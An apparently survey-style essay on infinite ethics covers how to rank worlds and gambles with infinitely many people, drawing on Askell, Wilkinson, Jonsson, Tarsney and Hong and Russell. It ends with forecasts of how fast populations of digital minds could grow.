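Rankings based on running totals add up welfare in order of time. This works if each period's total is finite. But if infinitely many people are alive at once, a single period can have an infinite total, and we also need an order in which to add up those people's welfare.

Unlike time, which can have a first period, space has no first place from which to start adding up welfare. Suppose an endless row of planets has one person on each, except for planet 0, which is empty. Everyone to the right of planet 0 has welfare 1, and everyone to the left has welfare −1. If we count outwards in both directions from planet 0, the running total is always 0, but for the same lives it settles at 20 if we start at planet 10 and at −20 if we start at planet −10.

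### Cain's sphere

*Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (Askell 2018) discusses an example by the philosopher James Cain (1995). Infinitely many immortal people live at fixed places in an infinite universe, with finitely many in any finite volume. A sphere one foot across appears and widens by a foot a year. In one world, everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside is happy. The other world reverses this.

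At every date in the first world, finitely many people suffer and infinitely many are happy, so it seems better at every date. But someone who lives 100 feet from the centre is happy for 199 years and then suffers forever. Everyone else also suffers forever after a finite number of happy years, so the first world is worse for every person.

The conflict also arises when everyone's life is finite. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, describes a world in which one person is born each period and lives for two periods. The first person has welfare −2 and then 4, the second has −8 and then 16, the third has −32 and then 64, and so on. Every life is worth living, since the lifetime totals are 2, 8, 32, ..., but every period is bad, since the totals for each period are −2, −4, −16, ....

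The stakes in Jonsson's example quadruple with each generation, but population growth can have the same effect. Suppose each person has welfare −2 in the first period of life and 3 in the second, so every life is worth 1. If the same number of people are born each period, only the first period is bad. If the number doubles each period, the period totals are −2, −1, −2, −4, −8, ..., because each generation's good years coincide with the bad years of a generation twice as large. The running total then falls forever, even though every life is worth 1. The example streams avoid this by assigning each life's welfare to a single period.

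### The same people, born later

If the same people are born later in the delayed doubling future, Pareto for periods counts the delay as a loss and Pareto for people does not. If the delay also raises each life's welfare from 1 to 1.5, everyone is better off, so Pareto for people ranks the delayed future higher. But the delayed stream is then 0, 1.5, 3, 6, ..., which is still below 1, 2, 4, 8, ... in every period, so Pareto for periods ranks it lower. No ranking can satisfy both principles. If we delay and improve the steady future in the same way, only the first period is worse, so Pareto for periods does not rank the pair.

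Askell reaches a similar contradiction without growth, by spreading the same people over more generations. Suppose people grow from frozen embryos that can start developing at any time. The same people could be born three per generation with welfare 1 each, or one per generation with welfare 2 each. The first plan gives every generation a total of 3 instead of 2, but leaves every person worse off. Askell concludes that the value locations that matter are people rather than times, because a pattern of welfare across time doesn't itself benefit anyone.

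### Summing over expanding regions

Some philosophers have chosen places instead. Their method, called expansionism, starts at some point, adds up the welfare within a certain distance of it, and lets the distance grow. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed it in 1997. On their principle, one world is better than another if every bounded region has a uniform enlargement beyond which that world always contains more total welfare. A uniform enlargement adds a band of constant width around the region. The principle could use either people or places as locations. In 2014, Frank Arntzenius developed a version for spacetime that ranks actions by expected welfare.

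Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, defends a version with places in spacetime as the locations. World V is better than world W if, for every starting point p, there is some distance beyond which it is always true that

(V's total within distance r of p) − (W's total within distance r of p) > 0

The worlds are equally good if, from every starting point, this difference eventually stays at 0. The square of the distance between two points is the square of their distance in space plus the square of their distance in time. Wilkinson uses the worlds' shared past to match places between them. A future point in one world is the same as a point in the other if both lie at the same distances from the same past events.

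Because the ranking must be the same from every starting point, the rule cannot rank the row of planets against an empty universe. But it can rank many worlds with infinite populations. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* compares two such worlds. The first has one happy life at each point along a line, all at a single date. The second instead has one at each point at every later date. The first world has 21 lives within distance 10 of a point on the line at that single date, and the second has 148. The gap keeps growing with distance, and other starting points eventually give the same ranking.

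### Two spreading populations

The method is less decisive when populations spread at different speeds. Suppose planets are evenly spaced along a line and each settled planet has one inhabitant per period. The fast population settles one new planet in each direction every period, and its lives are worth 1 each. The slow population does so every two periods, and its lives are worth 1.5 each. To measure distance in spacetime, we need to decide how many periods count as equal to the gap between neighbouring planets. Starting from the first settlement, the totals are as follows.

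| One planet's spacing counts as | Cut-off distance | Fast population | Slow population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 10 | 87 | 76.5 |
| 1 period | 20 | 329 | 289.5 |
| 10 periods | 100 | 1,473 | 2,074.5 |

The fast population's lead settles at about 13% at the first rate, but at the second rate the slow population leads by about 40%. Moving the starting point does not change either result in the long run. The results differ because a region that covers many periods but few planets contains mainly the area around home, where both populations live and the slow one has better lives. Adding up welfare by date alone puts the fast population a third ahead.

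Wilkinson converts distance into time at the speed of light, and notes that other rates would give the same results in his examples. But in this comparison, changing the rate reverses the ranking, and it is hard to see a moral reason to favour one rate over another. Askell's formulation ranks two worlds only if every uniform rate of expansion gives the same ranking, so it leaves both this pair and Cain's two worlds unranked. In Cain's case, a region that grows faster than the sphere contains mostly people outside the sphere, while one that grows more slowly eventually contains only people inside it.

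### When the running difference never settles

Expansionism can also fail to rank worlds that differ only slightly. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a family that will celebrate Christmas every year forever could move to a house nearby. If we add up welfare outward from the old house, we count each year's lost celebration there just before the one gained at the new house. The running difference therefore alternates between −1 and 0, so expansionism doesn't rank the two worlds.

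Wilkinson's revised rule multiplies each running difference by the distance over which it lasts and adds up the results. If this sum stays within fixed limits, the worlds are equally good. If it grows without limit in one world's favour, that world is better.

The revised rule also fails to rank the two houses, although Wilkinson argues that it makes them equally good because each difference lasts for a shorter distance than the last. The distances shrink only in proportion to 1/t, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The sum therefore falls without limit if we start from the old house and rises without limit if we start from the new one.

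The chaotic effects of ordinary actions cause a more serious problem. Helping someone across a road delays other people slightly, which can change whom they later conceive, and the consequences may continue forever. Wilkinson models these consequences as an endless series of random gains and losses. The running difference in total welfare between helping and not helping then returns to zero again and again, however large the initial benefit.

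In this model, the revised rule almost never ranks the outcomes of ordinary actions, because the revised sum keeps changing sign. Wilkinson argues that the sum must go to plus or minus infinity, so one of the two outcomes is always better. The sum does leave any fixed range in the long run, but it has probability 0 of going to either infinity. By symmetry, the two are equally likely, and the zero-one law that Zame used allows each a probability of only 0 or 1. They cannot both happen, so each has probability 0. The initial benefit does not change this, because the random part of the sum grows faster.

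### Askell's four worlds

Choosing people as the locations leads to widespread incomparability by another route. Askell relies on four principles:

1. Pareto for people. This is strong Pareto with people as the locations, so it compares only worlds that contain the same people.
2. Transitivity.
3. Qualitativeness. Whether one world is at least as good as another depends on the pattern of lives in the pair, not on which particular people live them.
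4. The permutation principle. For any pair of worlds, another pair has the same pattern but with the people's roles reassigned in any way we like.

Askell's example compares two worlds, Clement and Stormy, each with infinitely many islands of four people. On each island in Clement, three people are happy and one is miserable. In Stormy, one is happy and three are miserable. Nobody lives in both worlds. Clement seems clearly better, and expansionism ranks it higher.

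Clement's people can be divided into three infinite groups, with A happy and B and C miserable. Stormy's people can likewise be divided into D, E and F, with D and E happy and F miserable. By the permutation principle, there is a copy of Clement that contains Stormy's people and a copy of Stormy that contains Clement's people. Group D alone can fill all the happy roles in the copy of Clement, because the group and the roles are both infinite. The four worlds are as follows.

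| World | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | A happy | B miserable | C miserable |
| Stormy | D happy | E happy | F miserable |
| Copy of Clement | D happy | E miserable | F miserable |
| Copy of Stormy | A happy | B happy | C miserable |

Now suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy.

1. Stormy is better than the copy of Clement, by Pareto, because group E is better off and nobody is worse off.
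2. The copy of Clement is at least as good as the copy of Stormy, by qualitativeness, because this pair has the same pattern as the original pair.
3. The copy of Stormy is better than Clement, by Pareto, because group B is better off and nobody is worse off.

If Clement were at least as good as Stormy, then by transitivity Clement would be better than itself, which is impossible. Clement is therefore not at least as good as Stormy. Dividing the groups differently shows that Stormy is not at least as good as Clement either, so the two worlds are incomparable.

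The result also holds without the islands, for any two worlds that have no people in common, if both have the same lowest and highest welfare levels and each has infinitely many people at both levels. It also holds for many pairs of worlds with the same people, if infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. The proportions make no difference. Suppose 99% of each generation in a doubling population has welfare 1 and the rest has −1. That future is incomparable with one in which different people live and the percentages are reversed.

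The first half of the argument also applies to the doubling and tripling futures if they have no people in common. The doubling future is better than a copy of the tripling future containing the doubling future's people, since everyone has 1 instead of 0.1. For the same reason, a copy of the doubling future containing the tripling future's people is better than the tripling future. If the tripling future were at least as good as the doubling future, these comparisons would form the same kind of impossible circle. Askell's principles therefore rule out the tripling future being better, as overtaking implies, but they don't imply that the doubling future is better. They also imply that delaying the doubling future makes it neither better nor worse if the delay causes different people to be born.

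One could resist the argument by denying that people's roles can be reassigned so freely. On some views, for example, nobody could have had different parents. Askell replies that the copies only need to be logically possible, and that who could have had which parents seems irrelevant to whether one world is better than another. This reply is persuasive for the islands, where the copies change only where people live and how happy they are.

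Askell keeps the four principles and accepts the incomparability. Wilkinson finds it unacceptable. In his example, we must let either every second person or every fifth person in an endless line be killed. A version of the four-world argument implies that the two outcomes are incomparable, although killing every second person seems much worse. Wilkinson rejects Pareto for people because he thinks a moral theory must be able to guide the choices people actually face. Expansionism correctly ranks killing every second person as worse, but if ordinary actions have endless random effects, it cannot guide those choices either.

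### Which locations count as the same

Jonsson looks for a middle way between treating people and treating dates as the locations of welfare. "The person born in year t" can mean a particular individual or whoever happens to be born then. Jonsson calls locations of the second kind "people at times" and supports them with Parfit's No Difference View, which lets us compare two policies as if the same people were born under both. The person born at a given time in one future is therefore the counterpart of the person born at that time in the other.

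This view handles two cases that cause trouble for its rivals. It ranks the world of bad periods and good lives above one in which everyone has welfare 0, because whoever is born in each period has a good life. In the second case, there is one person per period, and conserving a natural resource gives the welfare stream 2, 2, 2, 2, ..., while depleting it gives 3, 3, 1, 1, .... If the two policies lead to different people being born, Pareto for people does not rank them. If the locations are people at times, all but two have more welfare under conservation, and a principle of Vallentyne and Kagan's ranks it higher.

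Pareto for people can still conflict with Jonsson's version. Suppose an island houses one person at a time, and living conditions alternate between welfare 1 and 2. If the inhabitants come from an endless supply of frozen embryos, thawing them in a different order can make one person better off and nobody worse off. Pareto for people then ranks the new order higher, even though welfare in each period is unchanged. Jonsson thinks the order should not matter. This view is plausible if the choice determines who will exist, but harder to accept if identifiable people are waiting to learn their place in the queue.

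Jonsson's definition assumes one birth at a time, on the same dates in both futures, and he acknowledges that more complicated cases need a more flexible concept. Delayed doubling is one such case. Matching people by date of birth leaves half of each generation in the doubling future without a counterpart in the delayed one. If we match them by order of birth instead, everyone has a counterpart with the same welfare. Jonsson's reasoning seems to favour matching by order, because the same people would have been born later if the delay had not changed who was conceived. The delay would then make the future no worse. Under the same matching, the tripling future would be worse than the doubling future for every person.

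### Growth and the starting point

Explosive growth makes the choice of starting point much more important. Suppose two fleets leave home in opposite directions, each travelling half a unit of distance per period, and the population of each doubles every period. We can give welfare 1 to everyone in the right-hand fleet or welfare 2 to everyone in the left-hand fleet, and whichever fleet we don't help gets 0. If the expanding region starts ten units to the right of home, it eventually includes eight more generations of the right-hand fleet than of the left-hand one, and so about 256 times as many people. Helping the right-hand fleet is therefore better from that starting point, but helping the left-hand fleet is better if the region starts at home.

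Even if the left-hand fleet's welfare is raised further, expansionism does not rank the options, because choosing a starting point further to the right can outweigh any finite improvement. As with Pivato's averages, the starting point stops mattering if growth is subexponential, so with cubic growth, helping the left-hand fleet would eventually be better from every starting point.

### Growth and the observer's velocity

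Relativity creates a second problem, because observers moving at different velocities disagree about distances and durations. Wilkinson imagines a planet called Erid, where every generation, forever, lives identical happy lives. A visiting spacecraft would set the planet moving slightly without affecting anyone's welfare. For an observer at rest relative to the undisturbed planet, the visit would put the generations further apart in spacetime, so expansionism implies that it makes things worse. The ranking reverses for an observer travelling with the moving planet, because the generations are then further apart without the visit.

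With a steady population, a small improvement can outweigh this effect. If the planet moves at 1% of the speed of light, each observer measures the other version's generations as about 0.01% further away. If the visit also makes every life 0.02% better, both observers judge the visit to be good. But if Erid's population doubles each generation, the moving version falls behind by a factor that doubles about every 10,000 generations, so no finite improvement could make the two observers agree.

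One reply is to let each observer's verdict be correct for that observer, but then an agent could make an outcome better just by speeding up. We could instead require all observers to agree, but then the rule gives no verdict on a change as trivial as nudging a planet. Arntzenius discusses Cian Dorr's suggestion to use regions bounded by the paths of light rays, which are the same for all observers. But each region lies between an earlier and a later point, and observers moving relative to each other have equally good reasons to choose different pairs.

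Arntzenius also considers measuring distance by the spacetime interval, which is the same for all observers. Its square is the square of the distance in space minus the square of the time (in matching units), so any two events linked by a light ray have an interval of zero. The set of points within a given interval of the starting point therefore extends forever along light rays and can contain infinite welfare.

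Wilkinson keeps the interval and notes that our choices affect only places that light from us could reach. If we start from a point in our own past, we can influence only a finite part of each region, so the two outcomes differ by a finite amount there. His rule ranks one world higher if some starting point puts it permanently ahead and no starting point puts the other permanently ahead. He argues that this rule makes the two versions of Erid equally good, and he expects a similar rule to work in many curved spacetimes.

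The rule removes the dependence on velocity, but the starting point still matters. Suppose the planet in the moving version travels at 80% of the speed of light. If we start on the undisturbed planet three periods before the two versions diverge, the moving version's generations come about two periods later than the undisturbed version's, so the moving version stays one or two lives behind forever. Starting from a suitable earlier point on the moving planet's line of motion reverses the order, so the rule neither ranks one version higher nor treats them as equal.

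With a steady population, the gap has a fixed size for each starting point, so any lasting improvement to either version eventually outweighs it. If the population doubles each period, a gap of two periods makes one version's total about four times the other's, and choosing earlier starting points can make the ratio as large as we like. But Erid's population could not keep doubling forever without packing ever more people into the same space, because nothing can spread faster than light.

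## Choosing between gambles over infinite futures

A policy can only change the probabilities of outcomes such as the doubling future or early extinction, so choosing between policies means choosing between gambles. Expected total welfare can't settle the choice if the totals are infinite. A 50% chance of the steady future and a 51% chance of it both have an infinite expected total, so comparing expected totals doesn't favour the 51% chance.

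Comparing expected running totals avoids this problem when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, but it requires an order in which to add up welfare. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2023), Tarsney and Wilkinson looked for principles that need no such order and that almost every theory of infinite worlds already implies. The paper later appeared in the Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermism is roughly the view that the value of what we can do now depends mainly on its effects on the far future.

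### Adding up differences

Their principle for comparing outcomes is the sum of differences. At each value location, we subtract the second outcome's value from the first's, counting a location that doesn't exist as 0, and then add up the differences. If the sum is positive whatever order we add in, the first outcome is better, and if it is 0 in every order, the two are equally good. A sum that grows without limit in every order also counts as positive.

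| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Every later location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both outcomes have an infinite total, but the differences add up to 1, so the first is better.

If the gains and the losses are both infinite, their sum depends on the order in which they are added, and the principle doesn't rank the outcomes. When the locations are periods, the principle ranks the example futures the same way overtaking does, except that it can't compare the mixed doubling future with the delayed doubling future. For example, it ranks the tripling future above the doubling future because the tripling future loses 26.6 units over the first six periods and gains in every later one.

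### Adding up differences in probability

The principle for gambles compares two options by summing value-probability differences. For each location and each level of value, we take the probability of that level under option A, subtract its probability under option B, and multiply the result by the level. Option A is better if these products have a positive sum whatever order we add them in.

| Option | Chance | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Every later location |
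|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At location 1, A gives a value of 2 for certain and B gives it with a 50% chance, so the location contributes 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Location 2 contributes 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1, and location 3 contributes 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1. Every later location has a 50% chance of 1 under both options, so it contributes nothing. The sum is 1, so A is better.

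We can therefore ignore every location from the fourth onwards, even if our choice changes what happens there. Suppose that these locations each get 1 if a coin lands heads and we choose A, or if it lands tails and we choose B. Our choice then affects what each location gets, but not its chance of getting 1.

This helps us rank ordinary actions, such as helping someone across a road, whose chaotic effects can otherwise leave them unranked. If the odds at each later location are the same whether or not we help, those locations don't affect the comparison, and the ranking depends on the benefit to the person crossing the road.

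The solution conflicts with a principle called Negative Dominance, which Hong and Russell (2024) mention in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*. It says that one gamble is better than another only if its outcome is better in at least one possible state of the world. Suppose that option A benefits one person for certain, and also benefits either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered people in an endless line, depending on a coin toss. Option B omits the certain benefit and reverses the effect of the coin. However the coin lands, infinitely many people do better under A and infinitely many do better under B, so the sum of differences does not rank the outcomes. But everyone in the line has a 50% chance of benefiting under either option, and A adds a certain benefit, so A is the better gamble. Anyone who ignores chaotic effects for this reason has to give up Negative Dominance. That seems acceptable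 if the alternative is that helping someone across a road is no better than walking past.

### When the affected part is infinite

Tarsney and Wilkinson think that many everyday choices change the odds at only finitely many locations. Our influence can't spread faster than light, and life as we know it should end when the universe runs out of usable energy. After that, random fluctuations might produce conscious brains forever, and a choice today could affect which ones appear. But we have no evidence of how, so the odds are the same for every option.

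Choices that affect human survival are harder to treat this way. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. Both are unlikely, but if either has any probability, raising our chance of survival also raises the chance that infinitely many people will exist.

The affected part can also be infinite under some views of rational choice. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people face almost exactly the choice we face. Under evidential decision theory, our choice counts as evidence about theirs, so even a minor decision could change the probabilities of outcomes at infinitely many locations.

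In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence may support a probability distribution on which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. In that case, expected value theory ranks no real option above any other, even if the part of the future we can affect is finite and we set aside the rest.

### Changing the odds of an infinite population

For choices that do change the odds at infinitely many locations, Tarsney and Wilkinson work through several cases:

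| What the choice does | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Raises the chance of an infinite population, everyone at 1, from 50% to 51% | Better |
| Raises the chance of an infinite population, alternately at 1 and −1, from 50% to 51% | None |
| Changes which people would make up that mixed population | None |
| Raises the chance of 2, 6, 2, 6, ... instead of 3, 4, 3, 4, ... from 50% to 51% | None |

In the good population, each location contributes 0.01 × 1. Infinitely many such gains add up to infinity in any order, so no finite loss elsewhere could outweigh them.

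Ranking gambles that differ in the quality of an infinite population takes one more step. Suppose everyone has a 5% chance of a life at 2, a 5% chance of a life at 1 and a 90% chance of not existing, and we can raise the first chance to 5.1% and lower the second to 4.9%. This is plainly an improvement, but each location contributes 2 × 0.001 and 1 × (−0.001), so the total gains and total losses are both infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring each value from a baseline. With a baseline of 1, the contributions are 0.001 and 0, and the sum is positive. The choice of baseline cannot reverse a ranking, because the probabilities at each location add up to 1 under both options, so the same amount is subtracted from both.

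The verdict on the good population holds only if everyone in it is certain to have a good life. Suppose each person would instead have a 99% chance of a life at 1 and a 1% chance of a life at −1. An extra percentage point of probability then adds 0.0099 at each location through good lives and subtracts 0.0001 through bad ones. Both amounts sum to infinity over all locations, and no choice of baseline helps. Calculating each person's expected gain first (0.0098) would make the answer obvious, but it leads to a different problem, described below.

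In the mixed population, some people are sure to have bad lives if they exist. Raising the probability that this population exists from 50% to 51% produces infinitely many expected gains of 0.01 and infinitely many expected losses of 0.01, and their sum depends on the order in which they are added. Changing who would belong to the population also creates infinitely many gains and losses, even though the pattern of lives stays the same. Treating all options with the same pattern of lives as equally good would require strong anonymity, which conflicts with weak Pareto.

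In the last case, one set of values would lead future societies to accept more inequality, with welfare levels of 2, 6, 2, 6, ..., and another would produce 3, 4, 3, 4, .... Making the unequal values one percentage point more likely lowers the expected welfare of every odd-numbered person by 0.01 and raises that of every even-numbered person by 0.02. Adding up welfare in order of birth would favour the unequal values, because their running total is ahead from the fourth person onwards, but without an order the principle gives no answer.

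The choice of locations can also settle such cases. If each location is a whole generation with equal numbers of people in both positions, average welfare is 4 under the unequal values and 3.5 under the others. Every location then gains from the shift, so the baseline version ranks it as an improvement. Raising the odds of a mixed population would also rank as an improvement if every generation contained three good lives for each bad one. In both cases, some people's losses are outweighed by gains to others in the same generation. Such trade-offs made the case hard when people were the locations.

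Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite stakes strengthen the case for longtermism wherever we can compare our options, because almost all the infinite effects are in the far future. If the options in most choices about the long-term future turned out to be incomparable, they would see that as a good reason to stop ranking options by expected total value.

### Better odds for everyone, worse outcomes for certain

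The natural way to fill these gaps is to calculate the expected value at each location and then add these values. Frank Arntzenius, Bostrom and Chris Meacham each described a rule of this kind. Wilkinson (2020) shows in *Infinite aggregation and risk* that such a rule can favour a gamble that is certain to turn out worse.

In the example, a new energy source would bring large benefits for a time and cause pollution forever. Nobody knows when the benefits would begin, but the later they begin, the more people they reach. The numbers fit a population that doubles each generation. The table gives the change in welfare for each person.

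| Chance | Generation 1 (1 person) | Generation 2 (2 people) | Generation 3 (4 people) | Generation 4 (8 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| Expected change | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

In every outcome, one generation gains 2 units per person, and each of the infinitely many later generations loses 1 unit in total. The losses eventually exceed the gain, so every outcome is worse than leaving the energy source alone, even though everyone's expected change is positive.

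This can happen because there are infinitely many outcomes. In the tenth, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, the tenth generation gains 1,024 units, and the losses take another 1,024 generations to cancel that gain. Every outcome falls behind eventually, but there is no date by which all of them have. The expected running total is therefore always positive, starting at 1, rising to 1.5 and then 1.75, and approaching 2. If there were finitely many outcomes, all of them would have fallen behind by some date, and the expected running total would be negative from then on.

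Wilkinson thinks we should reject the energy source, because the point of choosing well is to bring about better outcomes. He supports this with a variation on the example. In the first outcome, the first person's gain of 2 equals the total losses of generations 2 and 3, so replacing all three changes with 0 leaves the outcome just as good. We can do the same in every other outcome by cancelling the gain against the losses that follow it. Nobody then has any chance of gaining, so the rule based on each person's expectation now rejects the energy source, even though the probabilities and the value of every outcome are unchanged.

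The conflict doesn't depend on adding up welfare. Hong and Russell imagine two teams, each divided into groups of 2, 16, 512, 65,536 and so on. In the first game, a coin toss picks one team, and then someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, everyone in the chosen team's nth group gets a cake. In the second game, nobody picks a team. If the first heads comes on toss n + 1, everyone in the nth group of both teams gets a cake, and if it comes on the first toss, nobody does. Each person has the same chance of a cake in both games, but the first always produces more cakes:

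| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes if one team wins | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Cakes if both teams can win | 0 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

Any growth factor above 2 has the same effect, so the groups could grow more slowly than this. For example, they could be the generations of a population that triples each time.

Hong and Russell find four ways to avoid the contradiction, and consider all of them radical. We could prefer gambles that are certain to turn out worse. We could deny that a bigger chance of a prize is always at least as good for someone as a smaller chance of the same prize. We could deny that gains to some people can make up for losses to others, which means either giving people unequal weight or leaving almost everything unranked. Or we could accept that a gamble can be better for each person and worse overall. Wilkinson chooses this last option.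 It oddly implies that reducing everyone's risk of harm can make things worse, but it seems the least bad of the four. A person's prospects matter largely because of what might happen to that person, and in the energy example we already know the outcome will be worse overall.

Wilkinson's own rule reverses the order of the calculation. We choose one outcome as a baseline, add up the differences between it and each of the other outcomes, and only then multiply each total by that outcome's probability. Every outcome of the energy gamble falls short of the baseline by an infinite amount, so the rule rejects the gamble.

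A stronger version of the rule compares the sizes of infinite differences. The doubling future exceeds the delayed doubling future by 1, 1, 2, 4, ..., and the delayed doubling future exceeds early extinction by −1, 1, 2, 4, .... These differences are nearly the same size so, like the hyperreal calculation, the rule implies that a 50% chance of survival is enough to justify growing now instead of waiting one period for safety.

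The rule still has gaps. A gamble that gives a 50% chance of 2, 2, 2, ... and otherwise nothing is at least as good as getting 1, 0, 1, 0, ... for certain. If the chance falls to 49.9%, the rule gives no answer when we can compare differences only location by location. If we add up the differences in order of time, any chance above 25% is enough to make the gamble at least as good.

### Any chance of an infinite gain

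If an extra percentage point of probability for an endless good future outweighs every finite loss, so does an extra trillionth of a point. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives an example called Dyson's Wager. You can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research on computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Donating to the research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of leading to infinitely many blissful artificial lives. The research has the higher expected value, and still would if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

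The problem arises even when all values are finite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability above zero and any finite value, there is some larger finite value such that having that probability of getting the larger value is better than getting the smaller one for certain.

Growth makes the problem worse because, with hyperreal values, any chance of the faster-growing future can outweigh the certainty of the slower-growing one. A fanatic would therefore care most about the fastest growth that has any probability, but there is no fastest growth if every growth factor has some probability.

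Most people find such conclusions absurd, but Wilkinson argues that rejecting them is worse. One of his arguments uses a series of trades. Suppose we would always accept a slightly lower chance of a prize if the prize became vastly better. If each trade lowers the chance by 1% of its current level, about 23,000 trades turn a certainty into a chance of 1 in 10^100. To refuse the final gamble, we must either refuse one of these trades or give up transitivity. Wilkinson also doubts that intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000.

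### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed ignoring possibilities that are improbable enough. Tarsney and Wilkinson think a suitable version of this proposal might let us disregard infinite computation and similar speculations.

Hong and Russell use a lottery to show one problem with ignoring small chances. A million people each have one ticket, and the winner gets a cake. If we ignore a one-in-a-million chance, the lottery is no better for anyone than getting nothing, although someone is certain to win a cake. Another problem is that any possibility becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so a rule for ignoring small chances has to specify how to group possibilities. Hong and Russell show that, under one natural way of grouping sequences of coin tosses, the rule can rank a small chance of one cake above twice that chance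 of a hundred cakes.

The proposal may also not apply to the choices that matter. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that efforts to prevent human extinction usually make small changes to middling probabilities. If there is a 49.9% chance of gaining 1,000 units, adding 1 unit whatever happens gives an expected value of 500, while raising the chance to 50.1% gives 501. If the prize is a trillion units and the change in probability is two in a trillion, raising the chance is still better by 1 unit. No outcome here is improbable enough to ignore. Whether the proposal prevents fanaticism about endless futures depends on how likely such a future is. If its probability is 10%, the proposal doesn't stop a one-in-a-trillion change in that probability from outweighing every finite good.

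### Putting a ceiling on value

Many economists avoid fanaticism by using a utility function with an upper limit. For example, the value of a history with n good lives might be

n / (n + 10 billion)

which approaches 1 as n grows. If nobody has lived before, ten billion lives for certain are worth 0.5, so they are better than any chance below 50% of infinitely many lives. But Ord objects that a ceiling changes how we value finite populations, because an extra happy life is then worth less the more people there are. In this formula, the first ten billion lives add 0.5 and the next ten billion add only about 0.17. It also gives every infinite future with only good lives the maximum value of 1, so it can't distinguish the steady future from the doubling or tripling future.

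The right choice also depends on how many good lives were lived in the past. If 90 billion have already been lived, ten billion more raise the value from 0.9 to about 0.909, while infinitely many more raise it to 1. The gamble is then better at any chance above about 9%, instead of 50%. Wilkinson calls this kind of argument the Egyptology objection, since we would have to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do now. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends such an argument against later criticism.

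Even with a ceiling on value, small changes in probability can matter a great deal. With 90 billion past lives and even odds between immediate extinction and an endless good future, one extra life for certain is worth about as much under the formula as raising the probability of the good future by 1 in 200 billion. More generally, Tarsney notes that theories with bounded utility can be as fanatical about such changes as expected value theory.

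### Limiting what we must do

Someone could instead hold that taking the improbable gamble is rationally permitted but not required. Tarsney distinguishes fanaticism, which requires us to give unlimited weight to small probabilities, from anti-fanaticism, which requires us to limit that weight. A general form of anti-fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles, namely that preferences don't run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle, and that any outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney therefore suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt a position between the two, on which we may rationally leave some of these gambles unranked.

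In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) develops a related limit based on stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. In Dyson's Wager, considered by itself, neither option dominates, because the malaria charity is certain to save at least one life and only the research could produce infinitely many. Tarsney argues that, if we are uncertain enough about how good the world is apart from our choice, dominance recovers most of the plausible advice of expected value theory while avoiding most of its paradoxes. But the method requires a ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't help with outcomes we can't compare, such as the mixed doubling future and early extinction.

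Moral theories can also limit our duties by giving extra weight to people close to us, or by counting only people who will exist whatever we choose. Theories of the second kind give no weight to making an endless population more likely, but they also ignore most of the harm that a climate policy could do to later generations, because the policy affects who is born. Tarsney and Wilkinson find such views less plausible than an imperfect way of adding up infinite value. They also distinguish which option is best from what we ought to do. A limit on duty can permit someone to fund malaria prevention even though the positronium research may be the better option, and it may permit someone else to choose the research.

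## How fast populations could grow, and for how long

Even a small chance of an endless future can dominate a decision, so it matters whether physics allows one. If the standard picture of the cosmos is right, physics doesn't, and only early extinction, of the seven example futures, could happen exactly as described. A population could double about a hundred times and then grow as the cube of time for billions of years, but the expansion of space would eventually stop that growth. The steady future would last much longer, but the energy it needs will also run out.

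### Copying minds

Copying software takes minutes, far less than the years it takes to raise a person, so the supply of computers would determine how fast a population of digital minds could grow.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 researchers and forecasters to assume that the first digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience, would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. Participants then estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

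| Humans matched | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 |

Each row is a thousand times the one above, or about ten doublings. If the medians are read as a single path, they imply a doubling every five weeks in the second year, every three or four months over the next three years, and every six months over the five years after that. The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries.

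Participants explained the fast start by pointing out that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trained the first digital mind could use the same chips to run thousands or millions of copies. After that, the population could grow only as new chips became available.

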